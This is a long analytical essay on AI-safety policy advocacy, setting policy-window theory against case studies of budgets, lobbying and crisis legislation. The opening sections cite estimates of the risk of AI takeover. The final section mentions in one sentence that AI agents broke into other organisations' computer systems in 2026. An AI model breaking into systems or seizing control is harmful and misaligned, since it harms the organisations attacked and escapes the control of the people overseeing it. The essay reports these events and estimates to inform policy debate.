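The 2026 post *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* makes the clearest argument that the moment has arrived. Its author runs CeSIA, a think tank that does the kind of advocacy the post recommends, and tells readers to discount the argument accordingly.

The author believed people in the field already knew enough to reduce much of the risk, but that companies and governments weren't using that knowledge. Most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers had probably never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. The release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model had brought a brief period of attention, and the author thought it was "now or potentially never".

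As a remedy, the author proposes moving people from research into advocacy. American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and the author would prefer equal numbers or even three advocates per researcher. If the American ratio applied to the roughly 500 people in the field worldwide, about 110 would be advocates, and about 140 researchers would have to switch to make the numbers equal.

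*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* also argues that officials need to hear the same message several times from different people, so funders should stop treating a second organisation with the same message as redundant. Multiple streams theory calls this repetition softening up. The paper bases its argument on research into how often an issue has to appear before people treat it as a priority, and on a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations changed attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations.

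The evidence that policymakers are unaware of the risks is mixed. Only one of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation contained the word "takeover", but a commenter pointed out that about 7% raised concerns about losing control of AI. Forty members of Congress, still only 7% of the total, had publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control. That was up from a handful in early 2023, and the number was doubling about every five and a half months. If that growth continues, waiting may be less dangerous than feared.

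*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* uses estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to show what political will could achieve. He put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world continues roughly as it is, and at about 19% with a strong international agreement that slows development. His earlier estimate of the risk with an agreement was 7%. These are one person's guesses, and advocacy can only make such an agreement more likely. If a campaign raised the chance of an agreement from 5% to 6%, the risk would fall by about a quarter of a percentage point (0.01 × 26 points). Anyone who accepts the estimates would still consider that reduction very valuable.

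The author argues that a disaster will persuade governments only if it is easy to interpret and officials already believe that such an event would be a sign of danger. This is a reply to people who would rather wait for a disaster. Mythos, another Anthropic model, had alarmed some officials about cybersecurity, but many of those the author met suspected hype and didn't go on to worry about loss of control. The author concedes that Mythos may have done more to raise awareness of cyber risk than every civil society group combined. The episode fits Kingdon's picture quite well, since an event created the attention and advocates had some influence over how officials interpreted it.

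CeSIA was too slow to make good use of the attention to Mythos, and the author advises other groups to prepare for the next crisis. That is good advice, but it assumes that another crisis will come early enough to matter. The post is more persuasive as an argument for doing more advocacy all the time than for this being the last chance.

Advocates can sometimes create an opening. The post describes how one ControlAI employee persuaded a cross-party group of Canadian MPs to sign a statement, which led to parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. Passing a law would take much more than hearings. Public pressure is most useful once a proposal is ready, because politicians under pressure want to be seen acting and may adopt whatever looks best at the time.

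Some funders support part of this argument. According to the post, Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving thinks many people who would otherwise join research organisations would do more good by founding or joining capacity-building ones. Her proposal would shift people towards training and recruitment, which take years to produce results, so it hardly depends on the current moment.

### How much of the urgency comes from AI timelines

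Funders' stated horizons shortened from "some time this century" in 2015 to 20 years in 2016 and 15 years in the later governance call. In 2026 the head of CeSIA thought a catastrophe was plausibly only a few years away. These statements don't all measure the same thing, but they show a clear trend toward shorter horizons.

A shorter horizon can reduce the expected number of windows from several to about one, even if politics doesn't change. If windows open every four years on average, a 20-year horizon would include about five, and a three-year horizon fewer than one. The four-year average would have to come from the study of politics, but the three-year horizon comes entirely from forecasts about AI.

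Faster progress in AI may also make windows more frequent. Open Philanthropy expected this in 2019, and by the CeSIA author's own account, Mythos and Fable 5 each drew officials' attention in 2026. If windows open every six months, about six will open in three years. An advocate of a single-window bet would then have to show that the first response will set the rules so firmly that the other five windows hardly matter.

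Most of the practical advice would still apply without short timelines, but the claim that it is now or never would not. Karnofsky would still have funded the field in 2016, though as a lower priority. Sherman would still want advocates to know congressional staff before a crisis, and the CeSIA author would still want officials to hear about the risks more than once. The CeSIA author has a similar disagreement with the policy analyst Dean Ball about whether acting now would lock in bad rules, and attributes it mainly to their different estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. Further research on how governments make policy is unlikely to resolve that difference.

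## Case studies of policy windows and prepared proposals

Much of the evidence that prepared groups gain most comes from case studies that apply Kingdon's multiple-streams theory to a particular reform. There are hundreds of these studies, covering dozens of countries, but few test the theory.

### How much of the research tests anything

In *A River Runs Through It* (2016), Michael Jones (not Bryan Jones) and his co-authors reviewed 1,933 publications since 2000 that cited Kingdon's theory. Only 311, about 16%, applied it, and most of the others mentioned it in passing. The applications covered 22 policy areas and 65 countries, with more on Europe than on the United States. Most (88%) used only qualitative methods, and just 39, or one in eight, stated clear hypotheses.

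Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, gave the field a better chance. They closely read 41 studies, mostly from a list that Zahariadis had compiled. Only three of them tested hypotheses:

- Robinson and Eller (2010) surveyed people working to prevent violence in Texas schools. The same people took part in defining problems and proposing solutions, so these two streams weren't separate.
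- Michael Howlett (1998) tested whether predictable windows are more common than unpredictable ones in Canada.
- Copeland and James (2014) set out propositions about economic reform in the European Union, but these were broad and often specific to the case.

As Cairney and Jones describe them, none of the three measured whether a prepared group does better than an unprepared one.

They partly blame the theory's convenience. A researcher can read one book, or a couple of its chapters, and write a publishable case study without using anyone else's definitions. Because each researcher can decide what counts as a window, the results are hard to combine. The hundreds of case studies that find a window and an entrepreneur therefore support the theory less than you would expect from their number.

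Some of the 41 studies complicate the advice to prepare. Zhu (2008) found that a proposal's technical infeasibility helped bring about change in China, whereas Kingdon expected specialists to discard proposals they considered unworkable. Six studies concerned ideas that came largely from other governments or international bodies, so the proposal a government adopts needn't come from a local think tank. Three others suggested that entrepreneurs can be more effective in local or regional government. A funder might look beyond national capitals for this reason, though three studies are weak evidence.

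Signé uses this literature to recommend ways of getting ideas adopted, but his examples are hypothetical, such as a city with rising pedestrian deaths and no councillor willing to champion the issue. A 2025 review he cites is more useful as evidence. Swarga and colleagues examined 98 applications of the theory in the Global South and found that foreign donors' money could override a country's own priorities. They also found that an issue could fail to reach the agenda even after the streams had joined, because governments lacked resources and their institutions were fragmented.

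### How often windows open

*Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows* (Howlett, 1998) is the most systematic study of how often windows open. Howlett counted mentions of six issues in Canada's federal Parliament: acid rain, nuclear power, Native affairs, the constitution, capital punishment and drug abuse. He counted them for every month from 1977 to 1992, so his data include quiet months as well as busy ones. He then looked for each of his four types of window.

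*Routine windows* follow the political calendar. Mentions of all six issues tended to rise after throne speeches, in which the government announces its plans. The correlations were only about 0.12 to 0.22, so throne speeches account for at most 5% of the variation in mentions of any one issue. Total mentions also rose before and just after elections.

*Spillover windows*, in which one issue draws in another, were clearest for Native affairs and the constitution, which rose and fell together (correlation 0.52). Acid rain and nuclear power were only weakly correlated (0.10), and capital punishment and drugs were not correlated at all.

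*Discretionary windows*, which politicians choose to open, appeared on two issues. Mentions of capital punishment in Parliament followed newspaper coverage by about two months, and mentions of drugs followed rises in violent crime. Howlett found little sign of discretionary windows on other issues.

Howlett reasoned that if most policy windows were *random windows*, opened by crises and accidents, mentions of an issue would follow no regular cycle. Instead, he found cycles in all six issues, ranging from four to 30 months. He concluded that random windows are rare, but cautioned that he had only six cases.

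That conclusion seems too strong for disasters. A parliamentary calendar can produce a regular cycle even if an accident occasionally produces a surge on top of it. The period included the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, but Howlett did not compare mentions of nuclear power with the dates of accidents. (Stuart Soroka criticised Howlett's work on agenda-setting in 1999, and Howlett (1999) published a reply.)

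Parliament can also discuss an issue many times without changing the law. Canadian politicians kept raising capital punishment after abolishing it in 1976, but a 1987 motion in the House of Commons to bring it back failed. Howlett's cycles show that an advocate will get frequent chances to argue, but not how often there is a real chance of changing the law.

Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that many windows for major policy change open, but most close before anyone has a chance to exploit them. They offer this as a general observation and don't give a count. If they're right, windows are more common than groups able to use them, which supports preparing in advance but not betting on a single window.

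### Disasters and repeated chances

Nobody seems to have established how long a typical window lasts, and Cairney and Jones list the size of windows among the questions researchers should revisit. Thomas Birkland's work on focusing events gives some idea of the range. His *After Disaster* compares the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, including events that led to little, which is a better design than starting from successful laws.

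The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, causing highly visible damage. According to Birkland, public outrage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation, and the Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990. The long debate before the spill supports the idea that softening up matters, but the roughly 17 months between the spill and the law would also have been long enough for a new group to hire a few people and take part. The Three Mile Island accident had less tangible effects and less concrete policy results.

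In *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland names conditions necessary for a disaster to produce new policy, including media attention, a subject that matters to much of the public, existing advocacy groups, and existing policy ideas. A funder can pay for the last two but has much less control over the others. The funder's opponents can prepare too. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that after an event some groups try to expand the issue while others try to contain it.

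Ideas that fail after one disaster can succeed after a later one. The bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988 and the explosion of TWA Flight 800 in 1996 each led to a presidential commission that made recommendations on aviation security. About ten weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed an aviation security law that went much further than earlier measures, though the problems it addressed had been on the agenda for years. Someone who worked in the field from 1990 to 2001 would have had three opportunities to promote solutions to them.

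A single reform can also need several couplings. Cairney and Jones cite studies in which a government adopted a vague solution and somebody then had to find a detailed one, perhaps at another level of government. They suggest researchers might treat this as a series of windows in different places.

### Three laws passed after crises

In her post on preparing for an AI crisis, Sherman cites three American laws as evidence that advance preparation works. She writes that the content of crisis legislation depends "almost entirely" on proposals already written, relationships already built and people already trusted. The timing of the laws supports part of her claim.

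| Law | What existed before the crisis | Who produced it | Time from crisis to enactment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Economic Stabilization Act, 2008 (the bank rescue) | A memo setting out options for rescuing banks | Treasury officials | 18 days after Lehman Brothers collapsed |
| USA PATRIOT Act, 2001 | Surveillance proposals that Congress had not passed | Mainly the executive branch | 45 days after the attacks |
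| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, 2022 | A recommendation to pass such a law | A commission created by Congress | 15 months after the SolarWinds hack became public |

Sherman writes that the terms of the bank rescue came largely from a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months before the crisis. She appears to have merged two documents. In April 2008, Treasury officials Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel wrote a ten-page memo on what the government could do if the banking system was close to failing. Their main option was to buy mortgage assets from the banks, and one alternative was to invest in the banks directly. The three-page document was a bill that the Treasury sent to Congress on 20 September, five days after Lehman collapsed.

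That bill would have given the Treasury $700 billion and barred courts from reviewing its decisions. The House voted down a longer version on 29 September. The law that passed four days later added oversight bodies, limits on executive pay and the release of the money in stages. Within two weeks the Treasury had announced that it would buy shares in banks, and it never made the large purchases of mortgage assets that it had told Congress it needed. The April memo probably helped officials think through their options quickly. But the bill changed a good deal before it passed, and legislators who had written nothing in April still secured important parts of the law.

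The PATRIOT Act is a better example of a prepared proposal passing when a policy window opened. The Justice Department sent Congress a draft about a week after the September 11 attacks, and parts of it had been proposed before. In 2000, for example, the Clinton administration had asked Congress to extend the law on tracing telephone calls to cover internet communications as well. Congress did not pass the change then, but included a version of it in the 2001 act.

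However, Congress set 16 of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, which created a scheduled policy window. In 2006 it made most of them permanent. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was using one of the provisions that were still temporary to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress ended that programme in 2015. The law's critics therefore got further chances to change it, but by then the early decisions had shaped surveillance for more than a decade. This is some evidence that early decisions can lock in policy, but also that the lock-in can be partial.

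In the third case, the preparation was unusually thorough. Congress set up the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in 2018, with sitting legislators as chairs and both officials and outside experts as members. In March 2020 the commission published more than 80 recommendations, including a national law on reporting cyber incidents. That December it emerged that hackers had broken into government agencies and companies through software made by SolarWinds. Sherman reports that the government implemented roughly 80% of the recommendations over the following five years. But some of the commission's members could introduce bills themselves, so it's hard to separate the effect of having a proposal ready from the effect of having its authors in Congress.

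The law also probably did not pass through a single window opened by SolarWinds. Ransomware shut down the Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel supply, in May 2021. Congress left the reporting requirement out of its annual defence bill that December, then passed it in a spending bill in March 2022, a few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. The law still left many details to a federal agency, which published its proposed rule in 2024.

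All these proposals came from people with official standing, which most advocates lack. When a Treasury secretary brings Congress a three-page bill during a banking crisis, Congress has to respond, but it can ignore an equally good draft from a think tank. Funders can try to overcome this disadvantage by training people who later take government jobs, as Open Philanthropy did. The cyber commission is perhaps the most encouraging precedent, because it gave outside experts a formal role alongside legislators. But Kashkari and Swagel could circulate their memo because they already worked at the Treasury, and their case doesn't show whether a philanthropist could have put them there.

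### The failures that case studies miss

The three laws are also limited as evidence because they all passed. Studying successful laws can show that somebody had prepared, but not how often preparation succeeds.

Suppose somebody has a proposal ready on 180 of 200 issues, and Congress passes laws on 20 of the 200, chosen at random. About 18 of those laws will have had a ready proposal behind them, so a researcher who studies only the laws will find preparation in about 90% of cases. Yet preparation made no difference, because Congress acted on about 10% of both the prepared and the unprepared issues.

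Ready proposals are common in Washington. Although Congress doesn't choose among them at random, an old draft behind a new law is weak evidence that preparation helped until one knows how many other old drafts were never enacted. Teles and Schmitt's comparison of the health reform and cap-and-trade campaigns at least includes one prepared group that failed.

Studying only laws that passed can also hide some of the benefits of preparation, because when a prepared group stops a harmful bill, there is no law to study.

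A proper comparison would start with a list of issues or groups, compiled before anyone knew the results. Researchers would then record how prepared each group was, for example whether it had draft legislation, experienced staff and contacts in government. They would also need a definition of a window that doesn't depend on a law passing, such as an accident above a certain size or the scheduled renewal of a programme. They would then follow both prepared and unprepared groups through several windows. Even this could overstate the effect of preparation, because funders tend to support groups whose issues already look promising.

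Several researchers have done parts of this. Birkland studied disasters, including those that changed little, but oil spills and nuclear accidents differ in many ways besides how well organised the advocates were. Howlett followed issues through quiet periods but didn't record which groups had prepared. Mark Smith's study of the US Chamber of Commerce counted failures as well as successes, but it covered only one, well-prepared organisation, so it had no unprepared group for comparison. Valéry Ridde in Burkina Faso and Sharma in India studied cases in which the streams failed to join, but these are isolated examples.

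Neither Cairney and Jones nor Signé describes a study that makes the full comparison. Funders could make such a study easier by publishing the specific aims of their policy grants before anyone knows the grants' results.

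## Statistical studies of budgets, agendas and lobbying

Statistical studies can cover every category in a budget, or a random sample of the issues lobbyists are working on, so unlike most case studies they include the years and campaigns in which nothing changed. They also give some idea of how much a well-funded group gains.

### The agendas projects

To compare attention to an issue over several decades, researchers need to sort hearings, laws and news stories into the same categories. Baumgartner and Jones started the Policy Agendas Project in the 1990s to do this for the United States. Its coders give each item one of about 20 major topics, such as health or defence, and one of more than 200 subtopics. They cover congressional hearings, laws, presidential speeches, Supreme Court cases and a sample of *New York Times* articles, mostly from the late 1940s onwards. The project also applies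 the topics to Gallup polls that ask Americans to name the country's most important problem. Researchers can therefore check whether hearings on crime rose in the same years as public concern about it.

The Comparative Agendas Project extends the scheme to other, mostly European countries, and the years covered vary. In Britain, Peter John and Shaun Bevan studied laws from 1911 to 2008. *Explaining Punctuations* (Baumgartner and Epp, 2013) reports that John and Bevan found 26 large shifts in lawmaking that attracted a lot of media attention and 11 that *The Times* didn't mention when the laws passed. They classed unrelated laws that happened to share a topic separately. A funder who relied on newspapers to spot policy windows would have missed about 30% of these 37 shifts.

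Budgets are easier to measure than laws because they are recorded in dollars. Baumgartner and colleagues reconstructed 60 categories of American federal spending back to 1947, correcting for inflation and changes in how the government classified its programmes. They used budget authority, the amount Congress allows agencies to commit, because agencies may spend the money several years after the decision.

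### Sharp peaks and long tails

If a government adjusted its budgets in proportion to many small, independent changes in the world, the yearly budget changes should roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Friction should instead let pressure build up, producing many tiny changes and a few huge ones.

Suppose there are 100 programmes. In a given year 96 of them get the same budget as before, two grow by 50% and two shrink by 50%. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is 10 percentage points. A bell curve with the same standard deviation looks very different:

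| Size of change, up or down | Programmes in the bell curve | Programmes in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1% | 8 | 96 |
| 1% to 10% | 60 | 0 |
| 10% to 50% | 32 | 0 |
| 50% or more | Less than one in a million | 4 |

Kurtosis measures this difference. To calculate it, take each change's distance from the average, raise it to the fourth power, average the results, and divide by the fourth power of the standard deviation. Every bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. The kurtosis in the example is (0.04 × 50<sup>4</sup>) ÷ 10<sup>4</sup> = 25.

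Kurtosis raises deviations to the fourth power, so one extreme year can dominate the result. Budget researchers therefore often prefer L-kurtosis, a related measure less sensitive to extreme values. L-kurtosis is 0.123 for a bell curve and can't exceed 1. Baumgartner and Epp calculated 0.571 for American federal spending from 1947 to 2009. The figure was lower for mandatory programmes such as pensions (0.454), which pay out according to a formula, than for domestic spending that Congress sets each year (0.579) or defence (0.622).

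Earlier researchers had also noticed the large changes. In 1966, Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky found that simple rules explained most agencies' budgets quite well, but they excluded from their model the years when the rules failed, which are the years that matter to a funder waiting for a policy window.

Pooling different programmes can produce a sharp peak and long tails even if no single programme changes in bursts. If half the programmes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points and the other half follow one with a standard deviation of 20, the combined kurtosis is about 5.9, compared with 3 for a single bell curve. Some of the pattern in federal spending probably arises this way, because disaster relief is always more volatile than Social Security. But Breunig, Koski and Mortensen (2010) measured spending categories separately, and Baumgartner and Epp report that L-kurtosis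 in the American categories ranged from 0.2 for interest on the public debt to 0.6 for Medicare, the health programme for older people. All are above the bell curve's 0.123, so pooling can't be the whole explanation. In Denmark, however, welfare spending had an L-kurtosis close to zero, so some budgets don't change in bursts at all.

### The general law of budgets

In *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) looked for the same pattern in several European and North American countries. They found it under presidential and parliamentary governments and at national and lower levels, although local budgets were less punctuated. In most countries, increases were more punctuated than cuts. They thought the general pattern probably came from how people and organisations process information, while differences between countries matched differences in their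 formal institutions.

Under the proposed law, budget changes follow a power function, in which each doubling in the size of a change divides its frequency by the same factor. If the exponent is 1.2, changes of at least 40% are a little under half as common as changes of at least 20%. In a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, changes of at least 40% would be about 700 times rarer than changes of at least 20%.

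A power function appears as a straight line when size and frequency are both plotted on logarithmic scales, so researchers had often treated a straight line as evidence of one. Christian Breunig and Bryan Jones, who co-wrote the 2009 article, later doubted this method. *Why Log-Log Plots Mislead* summarises the note of caution they published with Matthias Fatke in 2020. Other long-tailed distributions can look nearly straight on these plots, so "general law" may be too strong a name. But the claim that policy changes in bursts requires only more tiny and huge changes than a bell curve would produce, and L-kurtosis shows this without assuming a power function or any other formula.

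A companion article by Baumgartner and co-authors (2009), *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, compared institutions within the United States, Belgium and Denmark. In each country, kurtosis was higher in institutions where decisions take more effort to reach, as the friction theory predicts. For an advocacy group, this suggests that chances to influence the early stages, such as by getting a question asked in parliament, come fairly steadily, while chances to change a budget come in bursts.

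These studies are good evidence that policy changes in bursts, at least in spending. The evidence on regulation is more indirect, because a law that forces companies to test their AI models might barely show up in a budget. Yearly budgets also can't show how long a window lasts, since an increase looks the same whether Congress decided on it in two weeks or eleven months.

### Looking for the causes of individual bursts

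Baumgartner and Epp tried to find what triggers large changes in federal spending. They took 3,581 yearly changes in spending categories and counted the top 5% and the bottom 5% as punctuations, which gave them 360. This definition guarantees that about 10% of changes are punctuations, so where they occur is more interesting than how many there are.

Punctuations were about as common in presidents' first budgets (10.1% of changes) as in later ones (10.0%), with no clear trend over a president's time in office. This counts against the common advice to prepare for a change of administration, though a president can transform regulation without changing the budget much.

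News coverage was also a weak predictor of punctuations in spending. The study compared spending from 1996 to 2006 with topics on the front page of the *New York Times*. Because there were so few cases, it widened the definition of a punctuation to the top and bottom 10% of changes. Punctuations made up 23% of changes on heavily covered topics and 19% on the others. With only 26 heavily covered cases, the difference is about one extra punctuation.

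Public opinion gave the strongest result. After an unusually large shift in the public's policy mood on a topic, 34% of spending changes were punctuations, compared with 17% otherwise. Two other measures of opinion showed much smaller differences. Even after such a shift, about two-thirds of spending changes were not punctuations, so a funder who used these shifts as a signal would get many false alarms.

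The type of programme mattered far more. Disaster relief had 26 punctuations over the period and farm income support had 18, while Social Security had none. Hurricane damage varies far more from year to year than the number of older people does. This raises a problem for the theory, because a government with no friction would still have a punctuated budget if it paid for storm damage. Baumgartner and Epp accept this, but reply that wherever researchers have been able to measure both, government outputs have been even more punctuated than inputs. They admit that inputs are very hard to measure, and that almost nobody has watched officials at work to see whether they ignore problems and then overreact.

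The study gives no overall figure for how much its factors explain together. The closest is a comparison of the 50 states that tried to predict how punctuated each state's spending was. States with more punctuated tax revenues had more punctuated spending, but the full six-variable model accounted for only about 10% of the differences between states. The model also predicts which states have bursts, not when they happen. This fits the claim that nobody can date bursts in advance, though failing to find a predictor in one set of tests doesn't prove that none exists.

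### Repeat bursts in the same category

The shape of a distribution can't show whether a burst is the last one, because it leaves out the order of events. But Baumgartner and Epp list the number of punctuations in each of 67 federal spending categories. Of the 48 categories that had at least one very large increase between 1947 and 2009, 36 had another.

These counts probably overstate how often a real second chance occurred. A programme that Congress cuts by half and then restores will show a 100% increase, and a broad category such as higher education can grow twice for unrelated reasons. Large increases were also far apart on average. Higher education had five in about 60 years, or one every 12 years, which is too slow for a funder with short AI timelines.

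### A random sample of lobbying campaigns

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, chose their sample so that it would include campaigns that made no progress. They drew organisations at random from the reports lobbyists must file with Congress, giving the more active ones a higher chance of selection. They then asked a lobbyist at each organisation to name the federal issue he or she had worked on most recently. The answers ranged from prominent issues, such as trade with China, to narrow ones, such as how much a government health programme paid for social workers' services in nursing facilities.

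The study covered 98 issues. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years. They called a change significant if it was likely to have a large effect on the people it targeted and gave its advocates most or all of what they wanted.

| Outcome | Issues after two years | Issues after four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 | 58 |
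| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

Policy did not change on most issues, but where it did, the change was significant about twice as often as it was modest. This finding agrees with the budget data and covers regulation as well as spending. However, the researchers judged significance partly by what advocates had asked for, so a small group's complete victory on an obscure fee would count as significant.

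The campaigns were long, and on 62 issues lobbying had begun before the first two-year period and continued after it. Lobbying died down on only 11 issues during that period, in some cases because Congress had renewed a programme and would not return to it for several years. Baumgartner and colleagues found that such scheduled renewals were a fairly small part of lobbyists' work, so a group that prepares only for scheduled windows will often have little to do.

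Of the 98 issues in the study, 68 had not changed after two years, but ten of those, or about 15%, had changed by the end of the fourth. PPI, a think tank in Washington, objected that the study stopped after four years and suggested that the success rate might have passed 50% if it had continued. That is plausible, since about half of the 98 issues would have changed after six years if another 15% of the remaining ones had changed in the next two. The pace might have slowed, though, because lobbyists were actively working on all these issues when the study began and some would later have given up.

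Changing how people see an issue takes longer still. According to a review in the APSA LSS Newsletter (2010), from a section of the American Political Science Association, only four of the 98 issues were reframed at all. Baumgartner and Jones had argued that a change of policy image was central to the collapse of the nuclear monopoly. The two findings are compatible, because that collapse took about ten years, but they suggest that a two-year grant to change how officials think about AI will usually end before any such change occurs.

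### How much money helped

The side that spent more on lobbying got the outcome it wanted on 52% of issues, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions did so on 47%. Among individual organisations, no measure of resources had a correlation with success above 0.08, so each explained less than 1% of the variation. According to the publisher's description of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

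A campaign to abolish a 3% federal tax on phone bills shows how a rich and well-prepared group can lose. Congress introduced the tax in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War. Telephone companies led a coalition of nearly 100 groups, including consumer organisations, and nobody organised against them. In May 2000 the House passed their bill with only two votes against. Senate leaders had other priorities, and the session ended before the bill passed. By the time the next Congress met, the budget surplus that had made the tax cut affordable was gone, and the bill died in committee. Six years later, after losing several court cases, the Treasury stopped collecting the tax on long-distance calls, so the companies got part of what they wanted in a different venue.

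Money can still influence policy even when its effect is hard to detect. Large resources on one side tend to attract large resources on the other, and rich and poor groups often work together, which hides the effect of any one group's budget. Baumgartner and colleagues also note that existing policy reflects earlier lobbying. A wealthy industry that won 20 years ago may now only need to keep policy as it is.

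They therefore ran a statistical model that compared each side's resources with its opponents'. For groups seeking change, moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile of relative resources raised the estimated chance of at least modest success after two years from 17% to 32%. After four years the estimated effect was close to zero. For groups defending existing policy, the same move raised the estimated chance of success after two years from 76% to 94%.

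The study also states that the wealthier side tends to win when the gap in resources is large, but its figures only partly support this. When the side seeking change had a large advantage, policy changed on five of 12 issues, or 42%. Across all the issues with organised interests on both sides, it changed on 32 of 80, or 40%. When defenders of existing policy had the large advantage, it changed on only one of seven. The numbers are small, but money seems to help more with blocking policy change than with achieving it.

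The president's position mattered much more. When the administration defended existing policy, the estimated chance of change within two years fell from 24% to 6%. When it pushed for change, the defenders' chance of success fell from 88% to 29%. Some of this difference may arise because presidents choose issues on which they expect to win. The finding still supports Kingdon's view that a good proposal needs a favourable political moment. It also suggests a limit on what a funder can achieve, because no realistic grant changes who is president.

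Funders of policy capacity often hope to place sympathetic people in government. About 40% of the advocates in the study were themselves officials, and allies among committee leaders and senior agency staff were one of the few resources that correlated with a side's success. But the correlation was at most 0.18, and it nearly vanished in the full model for groups seeking change.

### The Chamber of Commerce

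Mark Smith's study of the US Chamber of Commerce gives a similar picture for a single organisation. Baumgartner told Karnofsky that the Chamber got its way about half the time, but Baumgartner and colleagues describe Smith as finding it largely unable to get what it wanted. The two descriptions may differ mainly in what they treat as a good result. In the lobbying sample, a group that wanted nothing to change would have got its wish on 58 of 98 issues without lobbying, so a 50% success rate would be disappointing for a group defending existing policy but rather good for one trying to change it. It's hard to say what the Chamber's money achieved without knowing how many of its priorities were defensive.

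The Chamber's priorities also tended to provoke organised opposition, because issues that unite businesses, such as labour law, often unite trade unions and consumer groups too. A small organisation working on a technical AI standard may face much less opposition, at least until the standard starts to cost companies money.

The lobbying results favour patience and give little support to a sudden burst of spending before an expected window, particularly if it provokes opponents to spend as well. They are less informative about a funder who starts work on a neglected issue. Every issue in the sample already had at least one lobbyist, so the study can't measure the difference between having one advocate and none. The Cato Institute's review of the book notes that money at least secures a place in the contest, and that the concerns of the poor are largely absent from it.

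## AI on the policy agenda, 2016–2026

AI is a good test of whether policy windows recur, because funders began preparing years before most politicians took an interest. American officials paid modest attention to AI from 2016. Attention jumped after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and again in 2026 after AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' computer systems. The two events were just over three and a half years apart, so a group that had spent everything on the first would have missed the second. But Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law after either event, so it isn't obvious that either was a policy window.

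### What officials noticed before ChatGPT

Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, applied Kingdon's theory to 63 documents on AI that the US federal government collected on its AI.gov website. The documents date from 2016 to 2020, total about 2,300 pages, and include budgets, strategies, technical reports and international agreements. Schiff went through them paragraph by paragraph and recorded each mention of a problem, a solution, a focusing event or an indicator. He labelled economic, military and technical concerns "traditional", and social and ethical ones "transformative".

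Nearly 96% of the focusing events and 84% of the indicators were traditional. Journalists had written a lot about biased facial recognition, wrongful arrests and self-driving car crashes, but few of the documents mentioned them, and almost none mentioned the public warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Some of this imbalance comes from Schiff's definitions, because he counted technical advances and victories at games as focusing events, and most researchers use the term more strictly.

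Innovation was the most frequent theme in 40 of the 63 documents and ethics in 12, although almost as many documents mentioned ethics (57) as innovation (59). The most common "problem" was the need to realise AI's benefits, and officials often valued public trust because it would encourage people to adopt the technology. Four kinds of solution made up 53% of the total: cooperation, mostly between government and industry; research and adoption; access to data; and training.

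Schiff suggests that two of Kingdon's criteria for a proposal's survival explain part of this. Proposals on privacy and bias looked feasible because those problems seemed to have technical fixes. Calls to reduce inequality or regulate AI strictly probably went beyond what American officials found acceptable. He also thinks agencies interpreted broad ethical goals in terms of their usual work, so that a road-safety agency would turn them into rules for vehicles. These explanations are tentative, because Schiff coded the documents alone and most came from the executive branch. Still, they suggest that a funder who wanted officials to worry about AI in 2018 needed to propose something an existing agency could do.

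In a second study, *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) asked whether politicians' attention to AI follows the public's. For 2017 to 2019, he collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. He modelled how the weekly totals moved together.

When public tweets rose by one standard deviation, congressional tweets were about 22% higher than usual in the same week, which is only about one and a half extra tweets from the whole of Congress. When *New York Times* coverage rose by one standard deviation, congressional tweets were 13% higher. A rise in congressional tweets went with only 2% more public ones. In a second model, which used earlier weeks to predict later ones, public attention accounted for 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention.

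Schiff found a reliable link between public and congressional tweets about AI in general and about its economic side, but not about ethics or international competition. Yet the share of congressional AI tweets that dealt with ethics rose from almost nothing to about half in three years. Specialists and journalists may have contributed more to that rise than the public did, which would fit the inside-access route that funders were paying for. Schiff's data can't settle this, because people who tweet about #AI aren't representative of the public, and a single news story can prompt both the public and Congress to tweet at once.

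*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports a field experiment on advocacy. In late 2021 the researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, randomly assigning each office one of six versions of the message. Some offices received a story, others received expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank. The messages also emphasised either technological competition or ethics. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) gives the example of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The researchers counted an office as engaged if it clicked on the material, or clicked to register for or attended a webinar in December 2021.

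Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the control group, and stories raised it by 34%, but the difference between the two is too small to show that stories work better. The ethical and economic versions did equally well. Offices in states with little experience of AI policy responded more, as did those in better-resourced legislatures.

These are relative increases. If 10 of every 1,000 control offices had engaged, a story would have raised the number to about 13, and a click doesn't mean a legislator will vote differently. But the emails went out a year before ChatGPT's release, so a think tank could evidently gain a little extra attention in a quiet period, without waiting for a policy window.

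### ChatGPT and the interval that followed

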